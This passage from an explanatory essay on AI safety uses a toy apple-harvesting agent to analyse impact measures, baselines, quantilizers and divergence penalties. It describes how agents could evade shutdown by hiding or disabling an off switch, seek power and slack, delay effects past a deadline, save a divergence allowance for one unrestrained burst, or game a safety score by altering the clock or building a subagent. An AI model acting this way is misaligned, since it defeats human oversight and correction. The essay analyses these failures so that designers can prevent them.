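Impact measures, which penalise an agent for its effects on the world beyond the task, can avoid this problem. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes scoring each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. The measure adds up the absolute changes, so an agent can never lower the total by dividing an action into smaller steps, since $|x+y|\le|x|+|y|$. If the measure squared the changes instead, splitting a change of 6 into two changes of 3 would lower the total from $6^2=36$ to $3^2+3^2=18$.

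Another option is to penalise the cumulative effect, but then it matters how often the penalty is applied. The table compares four penalties for taking the neighbour's apples.

| Penalty | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Two a day | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of each day's apples | 76 | 28 | 76 |
| Number of each day's apples | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Apples missing at the end, charged once | 14 | 14 | 14 |
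| Apples missing so far, charged every day | 88 | 56 | 24 |

The last penalty brings procrastination back, because an agent that takes the apples late is penalized for fewer days. This could easily happen in practice, because Krakovna and colleagues' general formula penalizes the agent at every step for how far the world currently is from some baseline.

The designer can combine the first two penalties. The second is the same for every schedule that takes 14 apples, so the best pace is still even. But taking 28 apples over four weeks now incurs a penalty of 56, compared with 42 for taking 14 in one week.

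A penalty on cumulative effects also needs a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three of them with several ways of measuring the distance:

- The *starting state* gives the agent a reason to stop all change, including change that other people want. In one grid world, agents with either of the two more refined measures took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.
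- The *inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. With five of the eight measures, the agent then put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken without its help.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. With this baseline, the agents avoided both mistakes.

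Like other one-step rules, the stepwise baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the end of that step, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future twice, with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards.

That assumption can also affect timing. In one test in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent had to cross a dog's path without running the dog over. Entering the path and then stopping there would have had an impact, so the agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross. The post also lists ways to cheat the measure, such as delaying an effect until after the period it covers. A farsighted criterion that stops at the deadline would also miss effects delayed until after the deadline.

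### When every working day carries a risk

Suppose that on each day the agent works, it has a 1% chance of causing an accident, however few apples it harvests. If it spreads the harvest evenly over seven days, the chance of at least one accident is $1-0.99^7$, or 6.8%, more than double the 3.0% chance if it finishes in three days.

This fixed risk favours fewer working days, just as the walk to the orchard did in the example of set-up costs. If each working day adds a fixed risk $F$ plus $q$ times the square of the harvest, and the risks are small, spreading fourteen apples evenly over $k$ days gives a total risk of about

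$$kF+\frac{196\,q}{k}.$$

Working seven days is best if $F$ is less than about 4.7 times $q$, and working three days is best if it is more than about 16.3 times $q$. In between, the agent should work four, five or six days. If it works three days, it should still harvest evenly, at 4⅔ apples a day. The one-step rules also lead to three working days, but with harvests of six, six and two, which raises the sum of squares from 65.3 to 76.

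If the risk comes from the agent being switched on, whether or not it is working, only finishing early reduces it. An agent that works for the first three days and is then switched off has a 3.0% chance of an accident. One that idles for four days before doing the same three days of work has a 6.8% chance.

An even pace has an advantage if someone is watching. Suppose the harvesting damages the trees, and the supervisor notices this after two working days and stops the agent. By then, an agent with an even pace has harvested four apples, one that rushes at the start has harvested twelve, and one that rushes at the end has harvested eight. But a supervisor who can watch on only three days that week would miss more than half of the steady agent's work.

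### What an agent gains from more slack

An agent that values slack can gain it in ways besides harvesting early. The apple agent starts with a slack of 28. Extending the deadline by a day would add six, and borrowing a ladder that doubles the daily limit would raise the slack to 70. If someone switched the agent off for a day, it would lose six units of slack. An agent whose score rewards slack therefore has a reason to extend its deadline, collect equipment and keep people away from its off switch.

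Researchers have made similar arguments about farsighted agents in general. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a formal model by Turner and colleagues in which optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal. It also cites earlier work by Cohen and others, who argued that an agent can make near-maximal long-term reward almost certain only if it has extensive control over threats to itself, including people.

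These arguments are about agents that maximise. A bounded target usually takes much less control to reach, but an agent that also minimises a safety score is optimising again. Minimising the sum of squares creates some of the same incentives, to gain time and avoid being switched off. With an even pace, the sum is 28 for a seven-day week, 24.5 if the agent gets an extra day, and 32.7 if someone switches it off for a day. The ladder is no use to this agent as long as the score counts apples, because two apples a day is well below the limit. But SED, the one-step score for extreme actions, measures a harvest relative to the current limit, so the same two apples would score only a quarter as much with the ladder.

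One argument for a short-sighted agent, such as one that minimises SED, is that it has no reason to prevent an interruption tomorrow, because tomorrow's score doesn't affect its choice today. A designer might accept a rush before the deadline if that meant the agent didn't scheme to keep its options open.

Scoring only one step at a time doesn't stop an agent from seeking more capability, because becoming more capable can improve its score for that step. Suppose an agent uses SEA, the one-step score for leaving much to do, and fetching the ladder takes all of day 1. The agent would then have fourteen apples left and six days on which it could harvest up to twelve a day, so SEA would be $(14/72)^2\approx0.04$. Harvesting six apples instead would score about 0.05, so the agent fetches the ladder to get the lower score.

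The target can also give the agent an incentive to avoid being switched off. Suppose the agent will be switched off after two days unless it spends the first day hiding the switch. It can harvest fourteen apples only if it hides the switch, and at most twelve otherwise. The aspiration algorithm therefore makes it hide the switch with certainty, whatever the safety score. To prevent this, the designer has to rule out such actions, or lower the target whenever people interrupt the agent.

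Looking ahead is less risky if the agent treats the length of the week as fixed. An agent that divides the remaining apples by the remaining days each morning keeps an even pace without comparing a longer week with a shorter one. If an agent needs a full farsighted criterion, the designer could get a similar effect by making the number of days and the daily limit constants in the calculation, so that no action can improve the score by changing them.

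Penalising gains in ability as well as losses may also help. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent could disable its off switch to reach its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents with the two more refined measures disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains. This difference did not appear in another grid world, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also warn that penalising gains can stop an agent from making useful changes.

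### Limits that hold every day but not for the whole week

A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of actions in a trusted distribution, such as the actions a careful gardener might take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, explains that if the agent picks from the top 10%, its expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. This is the main guarantee of quantilizers, and it doesn't require the designer to know what the harm is.

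The summary also says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the gardener harvests six apples on one day in ten, at random, and the tree dies if this happens seven days in a row. With the gardener in charge, a given week kills the tree with a probability of one in ten million. Now suppose an agent that wants as many apples as possible picks from the top 10% of actions each day. It harvests six every day and kills the tree for certain. If it instead picks a whole week from the top 10% of the gardener's possible weeks, the probability is at most one in a million. (A target of fourteen apples would rule out this schedule, but not every harmful combination.)

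Choosing from the top fraction $q$ on each of $n$ days can make a schedule up to $(1/q)^n$ times as likely, while a single choice for the whole period makes it at most $1/q$ times as likely. To keep the tenfold guarantee over a week of daily choices, the agent would have to pick from the top $0.1^{1/7}\approx 72\%$ of actions each day. It would then behave almost like the gardener and gain little from choosing.

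Daily choices are much safer if the total harm is a sum of daily harms that each depend only on that day's action, because the tenfold limit then applies to each day and therefore to the total. When harm depends on the combination of actions, the agent has to choose among whole policies. SatisfIA points out that doing this naively soon becomes intractable because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

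Laidlaw and colleagues found the same kind of accumulation in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The agent chose insulin doses, and its reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Its individual doses were only slightly lower than a trusted policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The researchers compared penalizing unusual actions with penalizing unusual distributions of states, or of states and actions, over the whole episode.

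| Training method | Health score in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| Best penalty on unusual actions | −73.4 |
| Best penalty on unusual states and actions | −47.6 |

Penalties over the whole episode also gave the best results in simulations of traffic and a pandemic, and in a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes.

Penalties don't always work, however. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in several grid worlds: a safe one, one that exploited a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many of the training runs, a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the real improvement, so no penalty weight would have ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both of the others.

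An agent can also save up its allowance for a whole episode and use it all at once. Developers often train language models with a penalty for diverging from a base model. The divergence measures how much evidence an observer would expect to see that the agent, not the base model, was choosing the actions. Cohen and colleagues point out that the divergence over a lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An agent could therefore copy the base model most of the time and use the whole allowance in one short burst.

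Cohen and colleagues prove that this burst can incur only a small penalty if the base model is an ideal learner that imitates people. In an unprecedented situation, such a learner can't rule out that people would start to behave in some new but simple way. An agent could therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then pursue its reward almost without restraint, even if the people it imitates would never do so. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. But the apple agent that minimises SED has similar timing, since it also looks harmless until it takes its extreme actions all at once.

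A daily limit prevents such a burst, and a limit on the whole episode prevents slow accumulation, so a designer worried about both problems needs both limits.

### Minimising the safety score too hard

An agent with a bounded target doesn't try to get as many apples as possible, but it may still try to get the lowest possible safety score, and it could lower the score without making anything safer. If the score is the sum of the squares of the number of apples the agent itself picks in each period, the agent could persuade passers-by to pick them or shake the tree until they fall. If the score is calculated by day, the agent could change the clock so that one day counts as two.

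*Towards a New Impact Measure* discusses a similar worry about an agent that has to paint one car pink with as little impact as possible. The agent might search through strange plans to reduce its impact slightly further. The post speculates that such a search would itself use energy and so count as impact.

Softmin selection favors schedules with lower scores without always picking the lowest. This weakens the incentive to search but sometimes leads to a harvest of six apples. The designer could instead treat the safety score like the target and accept any schedule that is good enough. Exactly 603 whole-number schedules deliver fourteen apples with a sum of squares of 34 or less, and none of them includes a harvest of more than four apples or a day of eating. The agent can choose among them at random.

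An agent might still meet such a threshold by building another agent that minimises the score as hard as it can. MIRI argues in its summary that quantilizers can avoid the corresponding problem with maximisers, because a good trusted distribution makes such delegation very unlikely.

In the apple example, the designer can also set a lower limit on the score, because no schedule that delivers fourteen apples in seven days has a sum of squares below 28. If an agent reports a plan that scores 20, it has either made a mistake or found a way around the measure, and someone should look at the plan before the agent carries it out.
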